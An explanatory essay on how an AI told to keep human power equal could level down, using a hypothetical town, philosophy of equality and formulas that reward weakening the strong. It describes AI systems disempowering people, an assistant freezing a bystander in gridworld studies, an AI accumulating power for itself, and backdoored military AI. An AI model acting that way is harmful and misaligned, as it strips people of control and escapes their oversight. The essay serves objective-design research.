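# Levelling down and equal disempowerment when an AI is told to keep human power equal

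## Measuring human power, and four ways to make it more equal

Levelling down means making people more equal by taking from those who have more without giving anything to those who have less. Philosophers mostly discuss it for wealth or welfare, but it also bears on a recent proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The proposal is to give an AI system the goal of increasing human power and spreading it evenly. Such a system could equalise power in unintended ways, by weakening the strong without helping anyone else, or by weakening everybody until all have equally little, which is called equal disempowerment. It could also end up with much of the power itself if its measure of power counts only people's.

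Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have worked the proposal out mathematically in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They want to guard against the risk that people lose control of events, suddenly or gradually, to AI systems with the wrong goals, and the risk that the AI might "concentrate power in the hands of a few".

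### Why give an AI a goal about power

Many people who work on AI share the worry about concentration of power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Power centralization scored 3.47 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, just below the top score of 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions, and 11% if governments and companies take the cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of damage or a lasting authoritarian regime, and the risk category includes unfair sharing of AI's benefits as well as outright control, so the 18% is not the chance of a dictatorship. The survey is better evidence of how highly experts rank the risk, and 23.5%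 of them put power centralization among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) gives a narrower estimate in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The number rests largely on gut feeling, as nonplus admits, and the breakdown may be more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, because a company would have to get past its own government.

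*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways human power could become more unequal. Someone could take over an AI-run army, through a backdoor or instructions an insider planted, gaining its strength and depriving its owner of it. Wages could shrink as a share of income until most income went to the owners of capital and land, and people with neither could no longer regain influence through work. A small early lead could also widen without any seizure if growth keeps speeding up.

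Disempowerment is a separate fear, because people can lose power without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a government can gain control at its people's expense, but several parties can also lose control at once. By one 2025 count, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, so a failure at these companies could affect many firms at once.

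Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* centres on a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned against a "handover" of society to AI. He wanted a future in which all humans have "greater agency and empowerment". Giving everybody more power is different from giving everybody equal power, because an AI can make people's power equal without increasing everyone's.

### From goals to bits

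An AI needs a numerical measure of power to pursue a goal about power. Heitzig and Potham define a person's power as how many different goals the person could attain, and how reliably. A goal is any condition of the world that someone might want, such as the east road being open tonight. The AI uses a model of how the world works, and of how a person would act if they had a given goal, to estimate the person's chance of attaining each goal. The estimate takes into account what everybody else and the AI itself are likely to do, and includes a discount for delay. The AI does not try to learn which goals people actually have, because those change and behaviour is a poor guide to them.

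Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, then combine the chances like this:

power in bits = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Each C is the chance of attaining one goal. Squaring the chances favours reliability. The derivation allows any exponent above 1, and the paper argues that 2 is the natural choice. Someone who can pick between two certain outcomes gets 1 + 1 = 2 inside the bracket, which is 1 bit. Someone who can pick between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, has a one-half chance of attaining whichever result they aim for. Each squared chance is a quarter, so the four add up to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so on this measure the choice between the two gambles gives them no power.

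When every option is certain, the formula depends only on how many options there are. Two options give 1 bit and each doubling adds another, so 1,024 options give 10 bits. Bits from independent decisions add up, so a person with ten separate yes-or-no decisions also has 10 bits. But people make mistakes with long menus, and past some length each extra option lowers their chance of getting the one they want by enough to reduce their total power. Bits therefore measure an *effective* number of goals.

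For a small test in the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham built a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells, in which a locked door stood between a simulated person and the cell the person wanted to reach. A robot learned to raise that person's power without any information about the person's destination. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but the test included only one person, so it could not show how the robot would affect equality between people.

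An assistant that serves one person can reduce another person's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 400 random gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. It uses a related measure of power, the influence of a person's actions on what happens over the next three steps. Compared with an assistant that acts at random, the assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the set-up. Both extremes came from the condition in which the assistant could move any box and also freeze the bystander. The figure was 27% for an assistant that learned to increase the user's influence and 96% for one that learned to guess the user's goal and serve it. In the case the paper examines closely, the goal-guessing assistant kept freezing the bystander whenever the user was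 near. The paper compares this to a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager while the rest of the team goes without.

In a preliminary follow-up, the assistant raised the sum of both people's influence. Among the 106 layouts where the one-user assistant had harmed the bystander, the bystander's influence now rose in 52%, with no significant effect in the others, and the user did significantly worse at reaching goals. The layouts are five-by-five grids, so the percentages won't carry over to offices or towns, but the results do show that an AI can reduce one person's power just by serving another. If the AI serves both, someone must decide how much each person counts. Yang and colleagues weighted them equally, but note that there is no ground truth about whom to put first.

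### Ada, Ben and the town's AI

In a hypothetical small town, Ada runs the utilities and Ben runs a bakery. Ada has ten yes-or-no decisions: whether each of four districts gets water, whether each of three town funds pays out, and whether each of three roads is open. If every combination works reliably, she has 1,024 options, or 10 bits. Ben decides whether the bakery opens and whether his van goes out, which gives him 4 options, or 2 bits. An AI system looks after the town's four pumps and decides whether to service each one tonight, which gives it 16 options, or 4 bits.

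An aggregate is a single score, computed from the power of all the people counted, that the AI tries to raise. The simplest aggregate adds up the bits, which gives 12 for Ada and Ben. Heitzig and Potham require their aggregate to have two properties.

The score has to be monotone, meaning that it rises whenever one person gains power and nobody loses any. If Ben gets a third decision and Ada keeps her ten, the score goes up. It also goes up if Ada gets an eleventh and Ben still has two, even though the gap between them has widened.

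The other property is inequality aversion, which economists know as the Pigou–Dalton principle. The score must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, provided that no power is lost and the weaker person doesn't become the stronger one. The plain sum fails this test, because moving one bit from Ada to Ben leaves them with 9 and 3, which still add up to 12. Heitzig and Potham want the aversion to be fairly strong, because human disempowerment is their main worry and they don't want the most powerful people to dominate the score.

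Whether a transfer of power loses anything depends on the unit. The paper measures power in bits, and each extra bit doubles a person's options. Ada loses 512 options when she goes from 10 bits to 9, while Ben gains only 4 when he goes from 2 to 3. A transfer that leaves both with 6 bits keeps the total number of bits the same, but their combined options fall from 1,028 to 128.

Now suppose that somebody tells the town's AI to make Ada and Ben equal. Here are four things it might do.

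**Change A.** The AI cancels eight of Ada's ten access codes and permanently leaves the valves, funds and roads behind them at their present settings. Ada keeps control of two roads, and nothing changes for Ben. Both people now have 2 bits. This is pure levelling down, because the stronger person loses power and nobody counted in the score gains any.

**Change B.** The AI takes seven decisions from Ada. It gives one of them, the road past the bakery, to Ben and puts the other six on a fixed timetable that no one can alter. Ada and Ben now have 3 bits each. Because Ada lost seven bits and Ben gained only one, this is a leaky transfer, in which the stronger lose more power than the weaker gain. The pair's total number of options fell from 1,028 to 16.

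**Change C.** Nearly everything goes on the timetable, including Ben's van. Ada can still open or close one road, and Ben can still open or close the bakery, so they have 1 bit each. This is called equal disempowerment, because everyone counted ends up with less power than before and in equal amounts. A town could get here gradually, by giving up one decision after another because the timetable seemed to run things better.

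**Change D.** Ada and Ben end up with three decisions each, as in change B, but the six that nobody could make after change B now go to the AI. The AI also gains ten new decisions, such as setting the price of water each hour and choosing the delivery routes. With its original four, it now has 20 bits, or slightly over a million options. AI-held power, meaning what AI systems could bring about by themselves, whoever owns or uses them, has grown by 16 bits, while Ada and Ben's combined power has fallen from 12 bits to 6.

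| | Ada | Ben | AI | Ada's and Ben's options, added up | Gap between Ada and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1,028 | 8 bits |
| Change A | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 | 0 |
| Change B | 3 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 16 | 0 |
| Change C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 bits | 4 | 0 |
| Change D | 3 bits | 3 bits | 20 bits | 16 | 0 |

The gap is zero after all four changes, so an AI whose only instruction is to close it has no reason to prefer one to another. Giving Ben eight more decisions and leaving Ada alone would also close the gap, but the AI has no reason to prefer that either. A different index of inequality doesn't help. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is also zero whenever everybody has the same amount, however small.

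Changes A and C harm someone and benefit nobody who is counted. A harms only Ada, while C also harms Ben, the person equality was meant to help. He loses half of the little power he had.

Change B is open to dispute because Ben gains from it. Being able to open a road himself may matter more to him than hundreds of combinations of valves and funds mattered to Ada, and residents who feared that she would cut off their water may be relieved. Others will think these gains don't justify leaving six decisions that no human can now make, even in an emergency. People can reasonably disagree about how many of Ada's bits one of Ben's is worth, because that is a value judgement.

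Change D raises the same dispute and another about the AI. A person's power already includes whatever they can reliably get the AI to do. If the AI dependably followed Ada's and Ben's requests, they would each have more than 3 bits, so most of its million options must lie outside their reach. Heitzig and Potham expect that their own AI might become more powerful than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand, and they call it debatable whether this is a problem so long as human power rises too. In change D, Ben's power rises by one bit and Ada's falls by seven.

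## The levelling-down objection, and whether it holds for power

Change A leaves Ada with two decisions instead of ten and gives Ben nothing. Few people would call that an improvement overall. Philosophers have focused more on whether such a change is an improvement in even one respect, and their answers affect how safely equality can be included in an AI's objective. Parfit (1995) named this problem the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?*. He was writing about how well off people are, and the objection may apply differently to power.

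### The objection, step by step

Parfit's target is telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Inequality can also have bad effects, such as envy, conflict, or some people ending up in the power of others, but someone who objects only to these effects is not a telic egalitarian. To separate these two concerns, Parfit imagines a Divided World whose halves have never heard of each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. In one version, half the people are at level 100 and half at 200, while in the other everyone is at 140. The unequal version has the higher average, and its inequality can't make anyone envious or subservient. Anyone who thinks the unequal version is worse because of the inequality must therefore think that inequality is bad in itself.

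The objection to that view runs as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, anything that removes it makes the world better in at least one respect.
2. Harming the better off until they are level with everyone else removes inequality, even if nobody gains.
3. So harming them in this way makes the world better in one respect.
4. But nothing can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
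5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit imagines that every birth produces twins, one of them blind, and that surgeons always move one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. He is inclined to think this would be justified, because the blind would gain so much. If the surgeons instead removed the eyes of the sighted and gave them to nobody, a telic egalitarian who regrets natural inequalities would have to say that this, too, was better in one way. An egalitarian who cares only about resources can avoid that conclusion, but would still have to say that it was better in one way if a natural disaster destroyed everything the better off own beyond what others have, even though it helped no one.

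The levelling-down objection seems to depend mainly on the premise that nothing can be better if it is better for nobody. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin calls this premise the Slogan and thinks that much of the objection's force comes from it. He attacks it with cases where something seems bad although it is bad for no one. One is a world where the worst murderers live better than the kindest saints. In another, a policy changes who will exist, and the people who are born have harder lives than others would have had. The policy isn't worse for them, because without it they would never have lived, but many people still think it made things worse.

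Parfit thinks the murderers make a better example without the saints, since comparing the two groups already brings in equality. He doesn't think it would have been better if Hitler had suffered for what he did without anyone else knowing, but his reason is that nobody has the kind of free will that would make suffering deserved. He finds "it would not have been better for Hitler" an inadequate reply.

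These cases seriously weaken the Slogan as a general rule, but they weaken the objection less, because Parfit never based it on the Slogan. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) says the objection needs only the narrower claim that it would not be in any way better if everyone suffered misfortunes that left them equally badly off. A person can believe in deserved punishment and still see nothing good in a world where everyone is blind. Parfit thought the objection had great force, but he did not call it decisive in either work.

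Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, finds something good in the blinded world because he treats equality as a part of fairness. He thinks it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and that unfairness is gone in the blinded world. He doesn't object to inequalities that people deserve. This is a problem for a score computed from bits, because the score contains no information about how Ada came to run the utilities. If she won a fair election that Ben chose not to enter, Temkin might not object to the gap of 8 bits at all.

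### Better in one respect, better overall

Temkin holds that any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist, someone who values equality alongside other things, so he can oppose blinding the sighted because the loss of so much sight easily outweighs the gain in equality. *Giving Up Levelling Down* (Brown 2003) points out that this reply still commits egalitarians to finding some value in levelling down, even if they never favour it on balance. Parfit thinks this commitment matters because a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better even when all its verdicts are right.

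An AI that maximizes a score acts on the total, so its designer needs to know whether levelling down ever raises that total. If it sometimes does, the system will sometimes level down, however many other values the designer has included. The designer can set aside the philosophical question of whether levelling down is better in one respect only if it always lowers the total, since the system then has no reason to choose it. The pluralist reply therefore protects Ada only if the weights keep the overall ranking monotone.

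The simplest pluralist score for the town is the total number of bits minus some weight times the gap between Ada and Ben. They start with 12 bits in total and a gap of 8. With a weight of ½, the starting position scores 8, change A scores 4 and change C scores 2, so the AI leaves things alone. With a weight of 2, the starting position scores −4, while A and C still score 4 and 2, so the AI ranks even change C, which halves Ben's power, above doing nothing. Taking bits from Ada raises the score when the weight is above 1, because each bit taken lowers the total by one and narrows the gap by one.

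Parfit called egalitarians who stay on the safe side of that line Moderates. He defended their position against the charge that it makes equality trivial. If inequality grows and nobody loses, someone must have gained, and a large increase in inequality usually requires a large gain, so the inequality and the gain "roughly march in step". A Moderate can therefore accept a move from everyone at 100 to half at 100 and half at 200, but reject a move to half at 70 and half at 200, even though that also raises the total.

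In a note he records a possible counter-example from Shelly Kagan, in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. The total hardly changes, but on some measures inequality rises a lot. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, shows how much trouble a roughly similar case can cause for a measure that Temkin favours, which adds up the differences between every pair of people. Suppose one person is at level 2 and everybody else is at level 1. Each additional person at level 1 creates another unequal pair, so with *n* people the inequality is *n* − 1, while the lucky person's extra well-being is still 1. This outcome ranks above everyone being at level 1 only if the weight on inequality is less than 1/(*n* − 1).

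For Ada and Ben, that again gives a limit of 1. In a town of 1,001 people the limit is one thousandth, and in a large city it is so small that equality has almost no influence on the ranking. If a designer set the weight by experimenting on two people, the score would reward levelling down once the AI served a whole street. Measures based on the average difference between people avoid this, as Gustafsson notes, and so does the Gini coefficient. Using them means giving up an idea that Temkin found compelling, that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it is worse for two people to be worse off.

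Extreme concentration of power also looks like one person rising above a crowd. Under a monotone score, that rise is an improvement as long as nobody else loses any power, which is much easier to accept for well-being than for power.

Whether levelling down is "better in one respect" also matters in practice. Suppose the weight on equality is 0.9, which is safe for two people. Cancelling one of Ada's decisions then lowers the score for power by 1 bit and raises it by 0.9 through the equality term, a net loss of 0.1. If the AI's objective also includes a small reward for saving money, and cancelling the decision saves an amount worth 0.2, the AI will cancel it. Without the equality term, the saving would have to be worth more than 1 bit. The score for power is monotone in both cases, but the equality term makes the penalty for cancelling a decision much smaller.

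### Counting the worse off for more

Parfit's alternative was to give priority to people who are badly off instead of valuing equality. On this view, now usually called prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, and the gap between people doesn't matter in itself. Parfit compares the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe than people lower down but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

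A prioritarian can still prefer the equal version of the Divided World. The worse-off half gain 40 each and the better-off half lose 60, but the gain may count for more because it goes to people who are worse off. A prioritarian has no such reason to favour levelling down, since Ada loses eight bits and Ben gains none.

This combination is useful for an AI objective. If everyone's power counts, and each further gain counts for less the more power a person already has, the score is both monotone and averse to inequality, as Heitzig and Potham require. It also needs no separate penalty on the gap, whose weight would have to shrink as the town grows.

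Temkin replies that prioritarians are no longer talking about equality. Suppose some people are at level 20 and others at 10 in one world, while in another some are at 2,000 and others at 1,000. The second world may be better overall, but he thinks it is plainly less equal, and a prioritarian has no way of registering that. Prioritarians also approve of vast gains at the top, provided that they don't come at the expense of the worse off. If Ada goes from 10 bits to 20 and Ben stays at 2, a prioritarian score rises. One can be glad for Ada if the gain is in welfare, but if it is in power, it sounds like the outcome the objective was supposed to prevent.

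Buchak (2023), in *Relative priority*, takes a position in between. She gives more weight to people who are worse off than their fellows, so comparison matters, but she denies that inequality is itself bad. Ada's rise would still count as a gain on her view, though a lightly weighted one. (Other critics of equality think what matters is that everyone has enough, which is the idea behind a floor.)

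In *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (2008), Ingmar Persson denies that prioritarians escape the levelling-down objection. Temkin uses an argument of Persson's that prioritarianism is as impersonal as egalitarianism. Suppose a benefit counts for more when it goes to Ben than when the same benefit goes to Ada. Ben receives no more than Ada would, so the extra value is good for nobody in particular. Anyone who rejects equality because of the Slogan should be suspicious of that extra value too.

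Levelling down might even look good in one respect to a prioritarian. Suppose the value of a person's power is the square root of their bits. Ada's 10 bits are then worth about 3.2, or 0.32 per bit. If she falls to 2 bits, they are worth about 1.4, or 0.71 per bit, so the average value per bit more than doubles. But the total value of her power falls by more than half, and an AI that maximizes the total would not count the higher average as a gain. Persson's criticism may embarrass prioritarians who rely on the Slogan, but it does not give the town's AI a reason to weaken Ada.

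### Equality only when somebody gains

It might seem simpler to keep valuing equality, but only when it benefits someone who is worse off. Parfit mentions a view of this kind for deontic egalitarians, who think equality is about how we ought to act rather than which outcomes are better. They can say that we have a reason to remove inequality only when, and because, doing so helps the people at the bottom, which avoids every form of the objection.

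The condition causes problems when it becomes part of a theory about outcomes, a view philosophers call conditional egalitarianism. Nils Holtug, whose discussion of the levelling-down objection Parfit calls excellent, is one of its critics. The town example shows one difficulty. If we judge the outcomes by equality alone, change B, with 3 bits each, is better than the starting position because it is more equal and Ben gains. Change A, with 2 bits each, is as equal as B, so it should also be better than the starting position. But nobody gains from A, so on the conditional view it isn't. An aggregate assigns each outcome one number, and no set of numbers for equality can fit all three judgements.

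A designer could still use the condition as a rule about changes, separate from the score, under which the AI may take power from a stronger person only if a weaker one gains. The rule would block A and C. It would allow B, where Ada loses seven bits so that Ben can gain one, unless the designer also set a minimum gain for Ben. The AI would also need to know which starting position to compare with, since a town that has already gone through change A looks like any other town where each person has 2 bits.

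### What is bad about unequal power

Some egalitarians reject the starting point of this argument. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, agrees that inequality is a great evil, but because of what it does to people. It can leave some of them in need, mark them as inferior, put them under the domination of others, weaken their self-respect, make them servile and spoil the relations between them. He says that equality without such reasons is "a merely arithmetic goal" whose value is impossible to grasp. On this view, levelling down does some good when it removes one of these evils. It would do none in the Divided World, since people who have never heard of each other can't dominate each other.

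The gap in bits is a poor guide to whether O'Neill's reasons apply. Those reasons concern domination and servility, which are about power, so they might seem to make a better case for equalising power than for equalising wealth. But suppose that Ada had nothing to do with the utilities and her ten decisions controlled only ten light switches in her own house. She would still have 10 bits, and the gap would still be 8, but she would have no hold over Ben. An AI that closed the gap by disconnecting her lamps would not reduce domination.

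So it matters whether Ada's power comes at Ben's expense. Philosophers and economists discuss a similar question about positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on how much other people have. Harry Brighouse, blogging as Harry (2004) in *More on Positional Goods*, summarised a paper he wrote with Adam Swift on what these goods mean for equality. They argue that levelling down a positional good can make some people better off in absolute terms in other respects, and perhaps overall. If a better degree would get one applicant the job, removing that advantage benefits other applicants by improving their chances.

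In *Priority and position*, Freiman (2013) is mostly sceptical of this argument but gives political power as the stock example of a positional good. Printing more ballot papers doesn't give anyone more influence over an election. Creating a new office doesn't increase the total amount of power either, because the office's power comes from existing offices or from citizens who used to decide for themselves. If the town appointed someone to decide when vans may drive, Ben and the other drivers could no longer decide that themselves.

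Power in bits is only partly positional. Drawing on Brighouse and Swift's account, Freiman proposes that a good isn't positional if people with less of it can benefit from an increase in its supply while their relative position stays the same. If Ada and Ben each get one more decision about matters that concern only themselves, Ada has 11 bits and Ben has 3. The gap is still 8, and Ben can now choose among twice as many outcomes. But only one of them can have the final say over whether the road past the bakery is open. The defence of levelling down therefore applies only to the power that people hold over one another.

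*Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) describes a "convergence thesis" based on positional goods, under which people who care about equality, priority or sufficiency may all favour a fairly equal distribution. Cass discusses problems with the thesis for education and wealth. It looks more promising for power over another person, because removing that power can add to Ben's own bits.

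### Ada's veto

Suppose the road past the bakery is Ben's only way out, and Ada decides whether it is open. Ben has four options, two of which involve sending the van out, so Ada can veto half of them. The AI then fixes the road permanently open. Ada loses one of her ten decisions, and her power falls from 10 bits to 9. How much Ben gains depends on what Ada would have done with the road.

Ben's two options without the van each add 1 to the sum of squared chances, because they are certain. Each option with the van adds the square of the chance that Ada lets it through. If she would always refuse, the sum is 2 and Ben has 1 bit. If she would refuse half the time, the sum is 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5 and he has 1.32 bits. With the road fixed open, the sum is 4 and he has 2 bits.

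| How often Ada would let the van through | Ben before | Ben after | Ben's gain | Ada's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half the time | 1.32 bits | 2 bits | 0.68 bits | 1 bit |
| Nine times in ten | 1.86 bits | 2 bits | 0.14 bits | 1 bit |
| Always | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 1 bit |

If Ada always refuses, removing her veto transfers power evenly from her, the stronger person, to Ben, the weaker one, so any inequality-averse score rises. This isn't levelling down, even though Ada loses a decision, because Ben gains exactly as many bits of power as she loses. If she would sometimes let him go ahead, he gains less than she loses.

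The bottom row is harder. If Ada would always let the van through, removing her veto doesn't change Ben's measured power, so on the measure it is pure levelling down and a monotone score falls. Yet Ben has gained something O'Neill would recognise, because he no longer depends on Ada's goodwill or has to worry about annoying her. The bits leave this out because they depend on what people are likely to do, and a veto that nobody expects Ada to use doesn't lower Ben's measured power. A cautious model that allowed for Ada changing her mind would include part of this gain, as the row above shows, but only as insurance against a refusal.

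The same point applies to Ada's rise from 10 bits to 20. If the AI's model correctly predicts that she would use some of her new power to obstruct Ben, his bits fall, and a monotone score need not rise. If she is friendly today and the model assumes that she will stay friendly, the score rises even though Ben now has a much more powerful neighbour.

The veto argument does not support most of change A. Even if the road Ada lost was the one past the bakery, the valves and funds may have given her no power over Ben. In that case, closing the funds to her takes away three bits of her power without freeing him from anything. It also matters whether the AI leaves the road open or shut. If the road was shut when the AI froze it, the AI has taken the decision from Ada and made her refusal permanent.

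Some of Ada's power may even have been useful to Ben. Freiman warns that levelling down can defeat its own purpose, and he imagines a cut in education that opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents the creation of six others. The same could happen with the town's water. Suppose a pump fails on half of all nights and Ada keeps the bakery supplied by switching valves. Once the AI freezes the valves, Ben can open only half the time. His two options with the bakery closed are still certain, but the two with it open now have a one-half chance, so his power falls from 2 bits to 1.32. He loses as much power as he would if Ada had a veto and used it half the time.

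The defence also fails if somebody else takes over the veto. If the AI takes control of the road from Ada and gives it to a contractor who refuses the van as reliably as she did, Ada drops to 9 bits and Ben stays at 1. If the score counts the contractor, their gain adds to the total but doesn't help Ben. If the AI keeps the veto and also refuses the van, nobody the score counts gains. The AI might instead let the van through every time, which would give Ben his full 2 bits for as long as it kept doing so.

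## Which formulas reward weakening the strong

Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about why a more equal outcome is better, but Enflo argues in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* (2022) that both can always use the same formulas. We can use calculus to check whether a formula ever gives a higher score for weakening Ada without helping Ben.

### The derivative test

The derivative of an aggregate with respect to Ada's power is the rate at which the score changes when she gains a little power and everyone else's stays the same. An aggregate rewards pure levelling down exactly where its derivative with respect to some person's power is negative, because taking a little power from that person then raises the score even though nobody has gained. Where the derivative is positive, weakening that person lowers the score, and where it is zero, the AI can weaken them slightly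 without lowering the score.

An aggregate whose derivatives are positive everywhere can never reward change A, because a large loss is a series of small ones and each lowers the score. It can't reward change C either, because the AI could carry out C in two steps, cutting Ada from 10 bits to 1 and then Ben from 2 bits to 1, and each step would lower the score. The test doesn't show whether the aggregate rewards change B, because Ben gains from it.

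An aggregate that passes the test everywhere is monotone. Broome calls the same requirement, applied to well-being, "the principle of personal good" and considers only ethical views that satisfy it. Amiel and Cowell (1997) point out in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* that the requirement has critics.

The table applies six aggregates to the town, with power in bits. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Ada and Ben are each 4 bits from their mean of 6, so the variance starts at 16. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two people drawn at random (possibly the same person twice), divided by twice the mean, and it starts at 1/3. λ is the weight on inequality. Maximin scores an outcome by the weakest person's power, and leximin does the same but breaks ties by the next weakest person's power.

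| Aggregate | Start (10, 2) | A (2, 2) | B (3, 3) | C (1, 1) | Derivative for Ada at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the gap | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean − λ × variance | 6 − 16λ | 2 | 3 | 1 | ½ − 4λ |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | ¼ |
| Mean × (1 − λ × Gini) | 6 − 2λ | 2 | 3 | 1 | ½ − λ/4 |
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leximin | 2, then 10 | 2, then 2 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | none (a list, not a number) |

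The formula that uses only the gap is the worst of these. Under it, all three changes score better than the start, and the derivative with respect to Ada's power is −1 wherever she is ahead of Ben. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) gives an example in which a manager picks one drink for two guests. The drink with the smallest gap is worth 3 to one guest and 4 to the other. Another drink is worth 5 and 8, so both guests would be better off with it, but an AI that minimized the gap would serve the first.

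### Adding the level of power

The obvious fix is to add an absolute term, one that rises with the amount of power people have, however they share it. In mean − λ × variance, the mean is the absolute term. Each bit Ada loses lowers the AI's score by reducing the mean, but may raise it more by reducing the variance. The starting position scores 6 − 16λ. Change B beats that score once λ exceeds 0.1875, change A once it exceeds 0.25, and change C once it exceeds 0.3125.

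Those thresholds make the formula look safer than it is. With *n* people, the derivative for each person is

(1/*n*) × (1 − 2λ × the person's distance above the mean)

and it is negative for anyone more than 1/(2λ) bits above the mean. Ada is 4 bits above it, so her power already counts against the score once λ exceeds 0.125, half the weight at which change A beats the start.

Suppose λ is 0.2. The start scores 2.8 and change A scores 2, so a designer who compared only those two would see no problem. But if the AI cancels three of Ada's decisions, leaving her with 7 bits and Ben with 2, the score rises to 3.25. Change B scores only 3, so the AI would cancel those three decisions, which benefits nobody, rather than make a change that gives Ben something.

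A designer can prevent this by keeping the weight λ small. If nobody can have more than *M* bits, nobody can be as much as *M* bits above the mean, so any weight up to 1/(2*M*) is safe. For a maximum of 10 bits, the limit is 0.05. If new technology later lets somebody reach 20 bits, the limit falls to 0.025, and a weight that was safe before may become unsafe.

With λ at 0.05 and Ben at 2 bits, the score falls if Ada rises beyond 22 bits. Someone who worries about concentration of power might see this negative derivative as a merit, because it discourages an AI from making Ada much more powerful than Ben. But once Ada is above 22 bits, the AI could raise the score by weakening her or by strengthening Ben, and weakening her may well be easier.

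Finance has the same problem, because investors often score a portfolio by its average return minus a multiple, λ, of the variance. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) compares an investment that is equally likely to pay 1, 2, 3 or 4 with one that is equally likely to pay 1, 2, 3 or 5. When λ is 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second only 0.5625, although the second never pays less. In another of the paper's examples, a risky asset's best possible return rises from 1.05 to 3 times the stake while everything else stays the same. The mean-variance investor then cuts their holding from about twice their wealth to 6% of it.

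Their repair lowers the highest payoffs to a cap before calculating the score, and sets the cap as high as possible without any payoff counting negatively. If we apply this to people, with λ at 0.2 and Ben at 2 bits, the cap for Ada is 7 bits. The AI then neither gains nor loses by cutting her from 10 bits to 7, so the repair removes the reward for this levelling down but adds no penalty.

### Safe weights for the Gini

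Mean × (1 − Gini) passes the test. For two people, it equals a quarter of the stronger person's bits plus three quarters of the weaker person's, so the start scores 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, higher than any of the three changes. With *n* people, an extra bit adds 1/*n*² to the score if it goes to the strongest person and (2*n* − 1)/*n*² if it goes to the weakest. Both amounts are always positive, but the strongest person gets very little protection in a large population. In a town of 1,000 people, 1 bit for the weakest counts as much as 1,999 bits for the strongest.

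The steeper version, mean × (1 − λ × Gini), allows more weight on equality, but it rewards weakening the strongest person once λ exceeds *n*/(*n* − 1). That limit is 2 for Ada and Ben and 1.001 for a town of 1,001 people. A weight of 1.5 is safe for two people but not for four. The limit never drops below 1, so a weight of 1 is safe for a population of any size. For the additive measure that Gustafsson criticised, the limit has no such lower bound.

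Enflo uses a rescaled Gini that reaches 1 when one person has everything, which puts her formula exactly at the limit. In her example, two people with 1 each score the same as one person with 1 and another with 2, because the larger total is cancelled out by the loss of equality. In the town, her formula scores both the start and change A at 4.

In Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, the dislike of inequality comes from the people themselves. They use a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. With two people, each person's score is what they have, minus α times the gap if they are behind, or minus β times the gap if they are ahead. If Ada and Ben share the same α and β, their scores add up to

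total − (α + β) × gap

which is the pluralist score again, so α and β must add up to less than 1. Shirali and colleagues keep both below ½ because they want to study people whose aversion to inequality is slight. Since the model averages the gaps over everyone else, this also keeps the sum monotone in larger groups.

Ben's own score, by contrast, rises at any positive α when the AI weakens Ada. If α is ¼, the score starts at 2 − ¼ × 8 = 0 and rises to 2 when the AI cancels eight of Ada's decisions. An AI that served only Ben and took this score as its objective would therefore have a reason to weaken her.

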